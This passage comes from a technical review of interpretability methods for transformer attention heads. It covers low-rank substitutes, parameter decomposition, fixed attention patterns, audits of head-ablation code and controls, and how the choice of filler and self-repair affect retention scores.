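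Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when its QK weights started from random values, and 11.2% when they started from the original weights. Freezing the original QK weights raised this to 12.4%, so training them produced attention patterns somewhat better suited to reconstructing the output than those of the original heads. He et al. do not report the model's loss or accuracy with Lorsa in place of its attention layers, so we cannot calculate a retention score from these figures.

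In the interpretability test, GPT-4o described each Lorsa head from the texts where it was most active, then used the description to predict the head's activity on other texts. It did the same for sparse autoencoders, a standard method that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. In 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Both methods scored worse in later layers.

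Some Lorsa heads respond to simple properties that together identify a number. When Llama processes "36+62=", three of them respond to the first number: one to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Other Lorsa heads resemble known types, including one in Pythia that suppresses the copying of an earlier subject.

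He and colleagues also traced each Lorsa head in Pythia to the original heads. About half came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (In their main text, they say about 25% draw on several heads, which doesn't match this count.) One Lorsa head that continues repeated phrases with "you" drew almost equally on two original induction heads. This supports their hypothesis, but the method partly determines how a function is divided among the learned heads. A year later, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a function that becomes clear only when several heads are studied together.

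They also object to Lorsa's rank-one outputs. A general copying head needs a separate output direction for each kind of thing it may copy, so Lorsa has to split it into several heads. Lorsa produced separate induction heads for "ve", surnames and abbreviations, which may be one behaviour split up by the rank-one constraint.

### Anthropic's replacement layer

A team at Anthropic had tried to avoid this by letting training choose the rank of each head. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from 2025, describe a wide attention layer that they trained to copy the output of an original one. To keep the new heads simple, they added a penalty on both circuits of each head:

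$$\left( \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_* \right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1,$$

where $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The range of $\beta$ is meant to separate unrelated behaviours while keeping a single complex behaviour together. For example, let $\beta$ be 0.75 and every singular value be 1. Suppose that one head contains two unrelated rules, each with one QK direction and one OV direction. Each sum is then 2, and the penalty is 4 to the power of 0.75, or 2.83. Giving each rule its own head costs 1 + 1 = 2, so training favours the split.

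Now suppose an induction head has two QK directions for matching and two OV directions for copying, and a match along either QK direction must trigger copying along both OV directions. The penalty for a single head is again 2.83. Splitting it by QK direction gives two heads that each need both OV directions, which raises the total penalty to 2 × 2^0.75, or 3.36, so training should keep it as one head.

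The layer learned some interpretable heads, including heads for simple rules of this kind and others that appeared to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues mostly blame the training. They found it hard to run many heads efficiently, had many possible loss functions and settings, and lacked a clear measure for comparing results. They thought the approach could probably work, but not easily, and turned to smaller experiments that each addressed one part of the problem. The update gives no retention figure for the replacement layer.

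Jermyn and colleagues kept the original attention patterns and trained 100,000 features to carry information along mixtures of those patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head's pattern, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence that the model spreads some functions over several heads.

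In another experiment, the team tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-one QK features, but could not match them well while keeping the number of active features far below the head's dimension. Roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not help. The team suspected that rank-one QK features cannot describe attention patterns efficiently, and moved on to features of higher rank. A different design by He and colleagues ran into the same limit, which makes poor training a less likely explanation for either failure. In 2026 Luger and colleagues still suspected that no sum of rank-one heads could approximate every real head well, though they thought ranks of two to six might be enough for most functions.

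### Splitting the weights into rank-one parts

Lorsa learns new weights, whereas parameter decomposition divides up the weights a model already has. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each matrix into rank-one parts, as singular value decomposition does, but allows more parts than the matrix's rank, so they need not be orthogonal. It trains the parts so that only a few matter on any one input. Researchers can then ablate the rest and see whether the model still works.

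*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied this method to a toy two-layer model that performs induction. One rank-one part was enough for each of the query and key matrices in both layers, and for the value matrix in the first layer. The value matrix in the second layer, which carries the token to be copied, needed 11 parts, with about five active at a time. The paper attributes this to the need to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The query and key matrices presumably needed only one part each because the task has one fixed trigger, since a single direction could hardly match 128 different tokens with each other. The method needed fewer parts than a truncated singular value decomposition to match the full model's output distribution.

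In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) moved from toy models to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads. They split its 24 weight matrices, including those of the MLP layers, into 38,912 rank-one parts. About 10,000 of these remained in use, a little over half of 18,432 (24 × 768), the upper limit on the matrices' combined rank. The improved method uses adversarial ablation, which involves searching for harmful ways to remove the supposedly unimportant parts, much as Gross and colleagues assumed the worst case for their remainders.

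Goodfire, which did the work, argues in an explainer that parts that are rarely needed and still reproduce the model's behaviour reveal real structure in the computation. The adversarial step strengthens that argument because parts that reproduce the behaviour under only one convenient ablation would fail it. As with the trained masks, an account of what any one part does still needs its own test. The count of 10,000 doesn't measure how much behaviour the parts retain.

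### Fixed average patterns

A much simpler substitute keeps a head's values and output weights but uses the same attention pattern for every text. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) developed this method in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* to make training more efficient, not to explain heads. But it also tests the hypothesis that a head attends by position and ignores content.

They record a head's attention weights on a set of texts, average them, and fit the average with two lists of numbers:

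$$\bar a_{ij} \approx \frac{e^{\alpha_j + \rho_{i-j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\alpha_k + \rho_{i-k}}}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is a preference for position $j$ in the text, and $\rho_{i-j}$ is a preference for positions $i-j$ back. The head no longer needs queries or keys. Mean ablation makes the head's output constant, but this substitute still passes on information from the current text.

The main experiments replaced 25% of the 144 heads in a model with 124 million parameters. When the heads were replaced halfway through training and training then continued, the final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 0.66% higher than in the unmodified model. Replacing them at the end, with no further training, raised perplexity by 8.17%. The larger increase is the relevant one for judging what the heads were doing, because the smaller one also reflects whatever the rest of the model learned to do in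 their place.

In runs with three random starting points, deleting the same 36 heads halfway through training raised final perplexity by 0.81%, while fixing their patterns raised it by 0.66%. The fixed patterns therefore prevent only about 18% of the damage from deletion (their head-effect retention), although whole-model performance looks almost unchanged. Fixing the patterns of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised perplexity by 1.28%, so the choice of heads matters.

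The effects of replacing heads one at a time were also a poor predictor of the effect of replacing them together. Among the heads with the steadiest patterns, replacing a single head raised perplexity by 0.058% on average. For 36 heads this would add up to about 2.1%, but replacing all 36 at once raised perplexity by 5.1% before any further training.

Li and colleagues compared several rules for choosing heads and adopted the one that picks heads whose attention weights have the lowest variance across texts. The main alternative uses the KL divergence of each text's pattern from the average pattern. The two rules can rank heads very differently. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over a random half of the 100 tokens in each text. Each weight is then 0.02 or 0, around an average of 0.01, so the squared deviations add up to 0.01, but the KL divergence is 0.69. A second head gives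 the first token all of its attention on half the texts and 80% on the others, with the remaining 20% going to the next token. Its squared deviations add up to 0.02, but its KL divergence is 0.075. The variance rule would therefore fix the first head, while the KL rule would fix the second.

They tested both rules on Qwen3-4B, a trained model with 1,152 heads, and did no further training after the replacement. The five tasks cover everyday situations (HellaSwag), physical common sense (PIQA), school science (ARC-Easy), the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

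| Accuracy (%) | Intact | Variance, 10% of heads | Variance, 20% | Variance, 30% | KL, 10% of heads | KL, 20% | KL, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 52.3 | 52.0 | 51.2 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 45.1 | 43.8 |
| PIQA | 74.9 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 74.7 | 72.6 | 70.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.4 | 79.6 | 77.6 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 68.1 | 64.1 |
| SST-2 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 63.1 | 68.8 |
| BoolQ | 84.5 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 73.1 | 80.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
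| Average change (points) | | −0.4 | −1.8 | −4.8 | −3.3 | −12.1 | −12.4 |

The variance rule gave higher accuracy in all 15 comparisons. Under this rule, the model with 30% of its heads fixed kept 94% of the intact model's average accuracy. Guessing would average about 40% on these tasks, and the model kept 87% of the intact model's margin above that level. Li and colleagues did not delete the same heads from Qwen, so head-effect retention is unknown. The high average also does not show that these heads ignore content on every task, since fixing 30% of the heads lowered accuracy by 11 points on BoolQ and about one point on PIQA.

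On SST-2 under the KL rule, accuracy fell by 25.6 points when 20% of the heads were fixed, then rose by 5.7 points at 30% because the model became less biased towards one of the two labels. That label is correct for 428 of the 872 test reviews. The intact model gave it 479 times, but at 20% the model gave it 721 times. At least 293 of those answers were wrong, which accounts for about nine-tenths of all the errors at 20%. At 30% the model gave the label 580 times, so at least 152 of those answers were wrong, but the number of other errors rose from about 30 to about 120.

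## Two audits from 2026 of claims about head roles

The reference ablation sets the zero point of a retention score, so a mistake in it distorts the whole scale. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such a mistake in existing code for removing heads and worked out which controls a corrected experiment needs. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, tested whether heads that pass the usual checks carry the computation researchers would attribute to them. Both mostly intervened on whole heads, but their controls apply equally to low-rank substitutes.

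### Zeroing the wrong slice

A layer's output can be written as a separate term for each head, but GPT-2's standard code never computes those terms separately. It puts the 64 numbers from each of the twelve heads side by side and multiplies them all by a single matrix, the output projection, which stacks the heads' $W_O$ matrices. If $z^h$ stands for the 64 numbers from head $h$, the layer's output is

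$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z^h W_O^h.$$

Setting $z^3$ to zero before the multiplication removes the third head, because it takes away $z^3 W_O^3$ and leaves the other eleven terms alone. The code that Huang audited instead zeroed 64 entries of $y$, at the positions the third head's numbers occupy before the multiplication. But every entry of $y$ can contain contributions from all twelve heads, so the code deleted a twelfth of the entries that each head writes and left the other eleven twelfths of the third head's output in place.

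Two heads with one number each are enough to show the difference. Let their numbers be 2 and 3, and let the output projection be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer's output is (5, −1). Correctly removing the first head gives (3, −3). Zeroing the first entry of the output instead gives (0, −1), which matches neither head's output.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, as in "apple river stone cloud. apple river stone", and should predict "cloud". For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much zeroing it lowered the log-probability of the correct word, in nats. A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

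The correlation between the two sets of 144 effects was 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects under one method were all different from the top five under the other. Two random sets of five heads would also have no overlap 84% of the time, so the faulty method was no better than guessing at finding the important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap.

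Users of the faulty code could easily miss the problem, because the code still changes the model's predictions. Huang's corrected code includes automatic tests that check that the intervention zeroes only the requested head's slice of the projection's input and that switching it off restores the original output exactly. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) also zeroes heads at the input to the projection, and reads the width of each slice from the model so that the code still works when heads share keys and values.

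### Accuracy at the floor and near the ceiling

GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0.0% on a second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20. Huang included the addition task to check whether heads that matter for copying also matter for other things.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this check when it is at zero or near the ceiling. GPT-2 Small gets no answers right on the addition task, so removing any head looks harmless there, and any head that affected copying would look specific to copying. Near the ceiling, accuracy can hide a large effect, as it did with the suppressing head in Pythia 1B. The right word in the copying task had an average log-probability of −0.83 nats, a probability of about 44%, and could lose a third of that probability and still rank first.

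Huang therefore used log-probability throughout. On the addition task it averaged −7.44 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 1,700, so it could still rise or fall. The task itself is still unsuitable, because GPT-2 Small can't add and removing a head can't damage an ability the model lacks. A change in these log-probabilities probably reflects a general disturbance to the model's guesses.

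### Five heads against a thousand random sets

Huang split the 200 copying examples in half before measuring anything, then chose the top five heads on one half and measured them on the other, because choosing and measuring heads on the same data inflates their effects. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974).

On the second half, removing the five heads one at a time increased the loss by an average of 0.412 nats. Because the heads were never removed together, this doesn't test whether they can compensate for one another. Huang compared the result with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and with another 1,000 sets that excluded the chosen heads but matched their distribution across layers, which averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412. The layer-matched comparison matters because three of the five heads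 are in the first layer, where every later component can depend on them.

The evidence that the five heads specialise in copying is much weaker. Removing one of them also raised the loss on the addition task by about 0.273 nats, which leaves an excess of only 0.139 nats for copying. Of the random sets of five heads, 7.8% had an excess at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The effect on copying was still larger than that of every random set, but the excess shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2 the excess was 0.492 nats and no random set matched it, so the method can establish specificity, although it did not do so in GPT-2 Small.

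Huang doesn't claim that the five heads perform induction. The three in the first layer could not be induction heads of the usual kind, because those depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. A researcher who started with a copying task and an importance ranking might easily have called them induction heads.

All these removals used zeros, and Huang lists averages and resampling as checks still to be run. A LessWrong post from May 2026, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, shows that the choice of replacement can change the result. Its author was looking for the head in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that drives a feature responding to repeated words. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its average raised the activity by 7%. The author had already drafted an account of a one-head circuit. The second result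 is also inconclusive, because the average came from test sequences that all contain a repeat, so it may have preserved some of what the head contributes.

### How many random draws a control needs

Huang's thousand draws require no extra runs of the model, because each draw averages five effects from the 144 already measured. Removing sets of heads jointly, or testing random directions within a head, takes a new run for every draw, and researchers often use only one draw.

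Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, measured the risk in Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text as input. Earlier work had identified sets of heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. It had tested them either by blocking their attention to the image and measuring the drop in the correct answer's probability, or by steering their attention. Kadir and Sonntag scored steering as the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the right part of the image, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong part.

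They compared twelve chosen sets of 100 heads with random sets from the same layers. In the masking test, the random sets all scored close to zero. Two of the twelve chosen sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, at least 17 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. In the steering test, individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the chosen sets did better than its controls. One chosen set scored 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. A researcher who used only one random set could have concluded that the chosen heads steer the model far better or far worse than chance.

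*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found a similar contrast between language models. It first used one random set of heads for each control, then repeated the control with eight more sets. In OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point of each other, so the original draw was representative. In Pythia 1B, much of the apparent effect of removing random heads came from the particular heads drawn. A few draws are enough to tell whether a control has this problem.

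### Four kinds of evidence for a role

Suppose that a head does beat its controls, on fresh examples, with a correctly placed ablation. Quirke's stress test concerns the next step, from "this head matters for subtraction" to "this head represents subtraction". It separates four kinds of evidence:

- Necessity: removing the head damages one kind of task and largely spares the others.
- Decodability: a simple linear classifier can tell from the head's output which computation the prompt asks for.
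- Same-prompt repair: after the head's removal, putting back its original output at certain token positions restores performance.
- Cross-prompt transfer: putting the head's output from a prompt that asks for one computation into a prompt that asks for another pushes the model towards the first computation.

Quirke tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five families of short questions (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and times), with factual questions as a sixth family for comparison. For each model and family, Quirke zeroed heads one at a time and ranked them by the damage to that family minus the largest damage to any other. The top five heads were cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations.

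The selected heads also passed the decodability test. A classifier that read the five heads' outputs identified a question's family 76–93% of the time, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers did as well or better. Information about a question's family is apparently available in many places, so we learn little about a particular head by finding it there. Quirke therefore treats decodability as a description and not as causal evidence.

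### Qwen's time-arithmetic heads

Quirke's most detailed example is how Qwen answers questions such as "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?". Removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other family was 0.486 nats.

Quirke then put the heads' original outputs back at some positions and measured the share of the damage that this repaired. That share is the head-effect retention of a substitute that keeps the whole head at those positions and nothing at the others. For the leading head, L0H0, restoring the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring the positions where the model produces its answer repaired 6%. L0H0 therefore acts mainly while the model reads the question. For L21H2, another of the five heads, restoring the answer positions repaired all of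 the damage. A score for the five heads together mixes these two roles.

On this evidence, a researcher might claim that L0H0 represents the choice between adding and subtracting hours. The transfer test checks this claim by replacing the head's output on a target prompt with its output on a source prompt. For example, the source can be "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?", whose answer is 8:00, and the target can be the same question with "before", whose answer is 2:00. If L0H0 represents the instruction to add, the replacement should make 8:00 more likely on the target prompt. In Qwen, replacing L0H0's output throughout the prompt raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability.

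This gain does not show that the patch carried an instruction to add, because the same-computation control produced a slightly larger one. In the control, the source and target prompts ask for the same operation but differ in other respects. For example, the source might be "What time is it 2 hours before 9:00?" and the target another subtraction question. The patch cannot change the operation in this case, yet it raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.338 nats. Whatever raises the source's answer in the control can also act in the first experiment, and its effect is large enough to account for the entire gain there.

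Quirke also found that the patch made other candidate answers, including impossible times, more likely along with the source's answer. The head therefore seems to carry general context from the source prompt. This is plausible because a head in the first layer can read only the tokens themselves, so replacing its output could simply bring the source's numbers into the target.

The 82% repair is compatible with all this. Repair restores the head's own output on the same prompt, which includes the numbers, the wording and the operation, so it succeeds whichever of these the later layers use. A high score shows when the head contributes, but doesn't identify what it contributes.

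Other heads gave the same combination of high repair and failed transfer:

| Head | Questions | Repaired at prompt positions | Repaired at answer positions | Transfer gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen L0H0 | Times | 82% | 6% | 1.209 |
| Llama L0H5 | Digit properties | 100% | −2% | 0.001 |
| Llama L8H11 | Comparison | 95% | 21% | −0.210 |
| Llama L6H4 | Comparison | 104% | −2% | −0.015 |
| Mistral L25H12 | Dates | 102% | −2% | 0.001 |
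| Mistral L8H1 | Comparison | 95% | 0% | 0.126 |

The near-zero gains are less informative than the Qwen result. Removing Llama's L0H5 worsens performance by only 0.118 nats, so the head might be too weak to redirect an answer even if it performs the computation. The rest of the model also processes "before" in the target prompt, and a single patched head has to overcome the effect of that word.

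Quirke recommends another control, in which the source and target share an answer but require different computations. If patching between "largest" and "smallest" questions with the same answer has as much effect as patching between ordinary pairs, the patch is probably moving something tied to the answer or to the prompt in general. Patching Mistral's top five comparison heads lowered the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 73.0% to 64.5% with ordinary pairs, and from 72.5% to 60.0% with same-answer pairs.

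### Where the stress test is incomplete

Quirke reports that the transfer tests cover about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family. The results also depend on short questions written for the purpose, 25 per family. The older results lack complete confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.209 and 1.338 doesn't show that the control has a larger effect. The case against the role claim requires only that the control's effect is not clearly smaller.

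A failed transfer is also weak evidence against a transferable state unless the same test can succeed when one exists. Quirke ran positive controls, including function vectors, but they cover only some regimes. Supplying an instruction that a vague prompt lacks is easier than overriding one that the prompt already gives, so a test that detects the first may miss the second. Likewise, success with a direction in the residual stream doesn't show that the test would work on a single head.

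The closest to a positive result came from a low-rank patch. In Qwen's L14H15, a head outside the selected sets, four singular directions (the second to the fifth) carried information about ordered choices such as largest and smallest. Adding the corresponding change to the residual stream at layer 18 raised the source's answer by 0.067, 0.127 and 0.222 nats at strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. But on ten questions where the model was close to undecided, the strongest version changed no answers, and same-answer controls could move as much. Because the effect failed these controls, it can't show that the transfer test is sensitive enough. The paper's main text presents it as proof of this, but an appendix correctly withdraws that claim. Even a clean transfer would be open to the objection that a patch can activate a dormant pathway.

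Quirke concludes that no tested head met all four standards, but says this doesn't rule out such heads. The computation might be spread over many heads or happen in the MLP layers.

### Controls for a low-rank retention test

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, applied several such controls to a low-rank retention test on the residual stream rather than a head. They trained a small set of directions to preserve a model's judgements of whether simple arguments are valid, and replaced everything else at one layer with an average. Two directions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and one at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B were enough to preserve these judgements. Accuracy averaged 99% on new examples and 96% on both argument templates held out of training and invented words. Removing only those directions reduced accuracy to chance, about 50%, but left performance on factual questions and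 multiplication largely intact.

The most useful control changed the answer labels. The models answered 1 for valid and 2 for invalid, so the kept directions might have carried only the choice between two digits. Kean and Boix-Adsera therefore asked the same two-option factual questions with the labels 1 and 2 and again with A and B. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, removing the "logic" directions reduced accuracy to 0% with the digits but did not reduce it with the letters, so those directions encoded the answer format. At layer 22, removing the directions did not affect accuracy with the digits, which rules out that explanation there. The layer 22 directions may still carry a finished verdict of valid or invalid, which needs only one dimension, while earlier layers do the reasoning.

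For a head, suppose the claim is that eight of its 64 output directions carry the instruction to subtract. The two audits and the related work suggest the following controls:

1. Make the cut on the head's own output, before the code mixes it with other heads. Check that keeping all 64 directions reproduces the intact model exactly, and that keeping none matches a separate removal of the whole head.
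2. Score the test with log-probability or another graded measure, and report the intact score and the score with the head removed. Use tasks on which the model is neither perfect nor hopeless.
3. Choose the head, the directions and their number on one set of prompts, then measure retention on another. Include new templates as well as new numbers.
4. Draw many random sets of eight directions from the head's own 64, and report where the named set falls among them. Some of these sets should carry as much of the head's output as the named directions do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its random control lacked this match, and so could not separate the effect of a particular subspace from that of any subspace the model uses heavily.
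5. If an optimiser or a classifier chose the directions, repeat the choice with the labels shuffled, as *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) did. Run the whole procedure on other heads in the same layer too.
6. Remove the eight directions and keep the other 56. Measure the damage on subtraction and on tasks that the model can do but that need no subtraction, some with the same answer format and some with a different one.
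7. Repeat the test with a second filler, such as the head's output on another prompt in place of zeros.
8. Move only the eight directions' content from a subtraction prompt into an addition prompt. Compare the result with patches between two addition prompts and between prompts that share an answer. The claim predicts a larger shift towards the subtraction answer than either control produces, and some changed answers.

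## What moves a retention score across the cases

The table below sets the main cases side by side. It leaves out Huang's audit, which removed heads without testing a substitute.

| Case | What the test kept, and how it was chosen | Reference ablation or filler | Measure and data | Score | Control | Where the account failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads (Redwood Research) | Inputs named by the account, amended five times | Both heads' outputs from other texts | Loss on web text that favours induction | 35%, later 89% | A more specific version of the loosest hypothesis | Longer matches; exceptions in the previous-token head |
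| Multiple-choice heads (Lieberum and colleagues) | Three query and key directions with the most variance | None; the full-rank swap counts as 100% | Loss on MMLU questions | About 100% | The full-rank swap | Random letters as labels |
| Copy suppression (McDougall and colleagues) | Directions named by the account | The head's average direct effect | KL divergence on web text | 76.9% | The same test on other heads, many above 50% | Single predictions; what triggers the head |
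| Bracket matching (Friedman and colleagues) | Four query and key directions with the most variance | None | Agreement with the original on familiar structures | Nearly 100% | New structures and deeper nesting | New structures |
| Largest number (Gross and colleagues) | The main directions of the attention scores | Worst possible values | Guaranteed accuracy on all inputs | 67.5% | Other types of proof | How the OV circuit copies |
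| Indirect-object circuit (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads found by path patching | Averages over sentences with three names | Logit difference on template sentences | 87% | The same heads removed from circuit and model | Some sets found by a greedy search |
| Trained mask (*Beyond Components*) | 8.7% of singular directions, chosen by an optimiser | Values from a corrupted prompt | Accuracy on indirect-object sentences | 89% | Random and largest directions, without figures | No test of each direction's role |
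| Fixed attention patterns (Li, Tai and colleagues) | Average patterns of the 36 steadiest heads | Deletion of the same heads | Perplexity after further training | About 18% | Random heads in the same layers | Questions about a passage |
| Time arithmetic (Quirke) | One head's output on half the prompt | Zeros | Log-probability on short questions | 82% | Transfer between prompts with the same operation | Transfer no larger than in the control |

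Three of these scores lie between 87% and 89%, but they measure different things, so ranking the accounts by score would be a mistake. Redwood Research's 89% is a share of the effect of two heads, Wang and colleagues' 87% is a share of the whole model's logit difference, and the trained mask's 89% is a ratio of two accuracies. Even within one case, a score depends on several choices besides the account.

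### A harsher reference raises the score

Suppose a substitute's predictions have an average KL divergence of 0.005 from the intact model's. If removing the head gives a divergence of 0.02, head-effect retention is 1 − 0.005/0.02, or 75%. If a harsher removal gives 0.05, the same substitute scores 90%. In a low-rank ablation, the filler used to remove the head also replaces the discarded directions, so changing it usually changes the substitute's divergence as well as the divergence from removing the head.

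In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured how far such choices move a published score. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, varying one choice at a time:

- **Heads or connections.** Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. Replacing only the connections outside the circuit gave much higher scores.
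- **Average or single example.** Filling the gaps with activations from one other sentence gave lower scores than filling them with averages.
- **Token positions.** Replacing activations at every position, including those where the circuit says a head matters, also lowered the score.
- **Size of the average.** The score rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences in the average. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

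The 87% could have been above 100% or below 0%, depending on what the researchers replaced and what they put in its place. The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which replaces connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%. These scores all divide by the intact model's logit difference, so the variation came entirely from those two choices.

A retention score also depends on whether the ratio is taken before or after averaging over prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Suppose that on two prompts the intact model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 1.75/2.05, or 85%. The ratios for the separate prompts are 75% and 500%, which average 288%. In the real data, taking the ratio for each prompt first also gave substantially higher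 scores.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. With the method held fixed, the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Small denominators can explain the outliers. Even so, Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

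They also studied tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiler instead of training, so the correct circuit is known. One of these models computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit has to include this connection if ablation means setting it to zero, because that destroys the position information, but can leave it out if ablation means substituting the value from another input, because that value is identical.

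Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, then marked down three automatic search methods that used resampling and missed it. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit that is correct under resampling, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In the indirect-object case, replacing activations with zeros tests whether the circuit can work out that a name should come next, while replacing them with averages over similar sentences already supplies that information. Researchers should therefore choose the filler to fit their account and say which of these two tasks the account is meant to cover.

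### The constant that does least damage

A filler can harm a model in two ways. It deletes what the head would have contributed, and it may also insert something misleading, such as a name from another sentence. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the second effect spoofing and propose a filler that keeps it to a minimum. They replace the component's output with one constant vector, chosen so that the model's predictions change as little as possible:

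$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on input $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are.

The best constant does no more damage on average than any other filler that is independent of the input. Zeros and means are themselves constants, so neither can do better. Resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random, so its expected damage is an average over many constants, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Li and Janson start from the mean and search by gradient descent, which finds a good constant but not necessarily the best.

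"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares fillers, the values that replace a component's output, on GPT-2 Small's attention heads and MLP layers in the indirect-object task. For the median component, the optimal constant, chosen to minimise the loss, did 33.0% as much damage as the mean, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeros. Because the optimal constant gives the model no more information about the input than the usual fillers do, the paper attributes most of their damage to spoofing, in which the filler misleads the rest of the model.

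Setting the reference with an optimal constant instead of the mean could greatly lower a retention score. In the earlier example, suppose the reference of 0.02 came from mean ablation. If the optimal constant did 33% as much damage, the reference would fall to 0.0066 and the substitute's score would fall from 75% to 24%. This comparison is unfair to the substitute if its discarded directions are still filled with averages. A fair test would optimise the constants for both, which should also lower the substitute's error.

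The choice of filler also changes which components look important. Li and Janson used a task-specific filler as their standard: the component's output on the same sentence with different names. The component ranking obtained with their optimal constants had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the standard ranking, compared with 0.825 for means and 0.590 for zeros.

Optimal ablation may understate what a head does in normal use. It selects the constant that best preserves the model's predictions, even if that constant works by making later components compensate for the missing head. The resulting figure is a good estimate of the minimum damage from losing the head's information.

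### Later components that mask a removal

Self-repair can make an important head look dispensable under any filler. In the indirect-object task, removing the name movers lowers GPT-2 Small's logit difference less than their direct effect would suggest, because later heads change what they write. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after the removal. Two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied 39% of the total change. These heads normally suppress the name that the name movers predict, so removing the name movers leaves them much less to suppress.

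Backup heads supplied much of the rest through a different mechanism. They attend to a name less when the name movers write it, and when the name movers stop writing it, they attend to it more and copy it. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the name's unembedding direction controls this shift in attention. For most backup heads, removing that direction from the change in their input made little difference, so they must be responding to something else.

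Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. They replaced single heads' outputs with outputs from other texts, then compared the change in the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the change in the logit itself. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3.

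The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Some of the compensation came from small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of what the head writes and cancel less once it is gone. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons differed between prompts, so no fixed list of them would cover a whole dataset.

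Repair can also occur when no later head or neuron responds at all. Before the final logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else changes,

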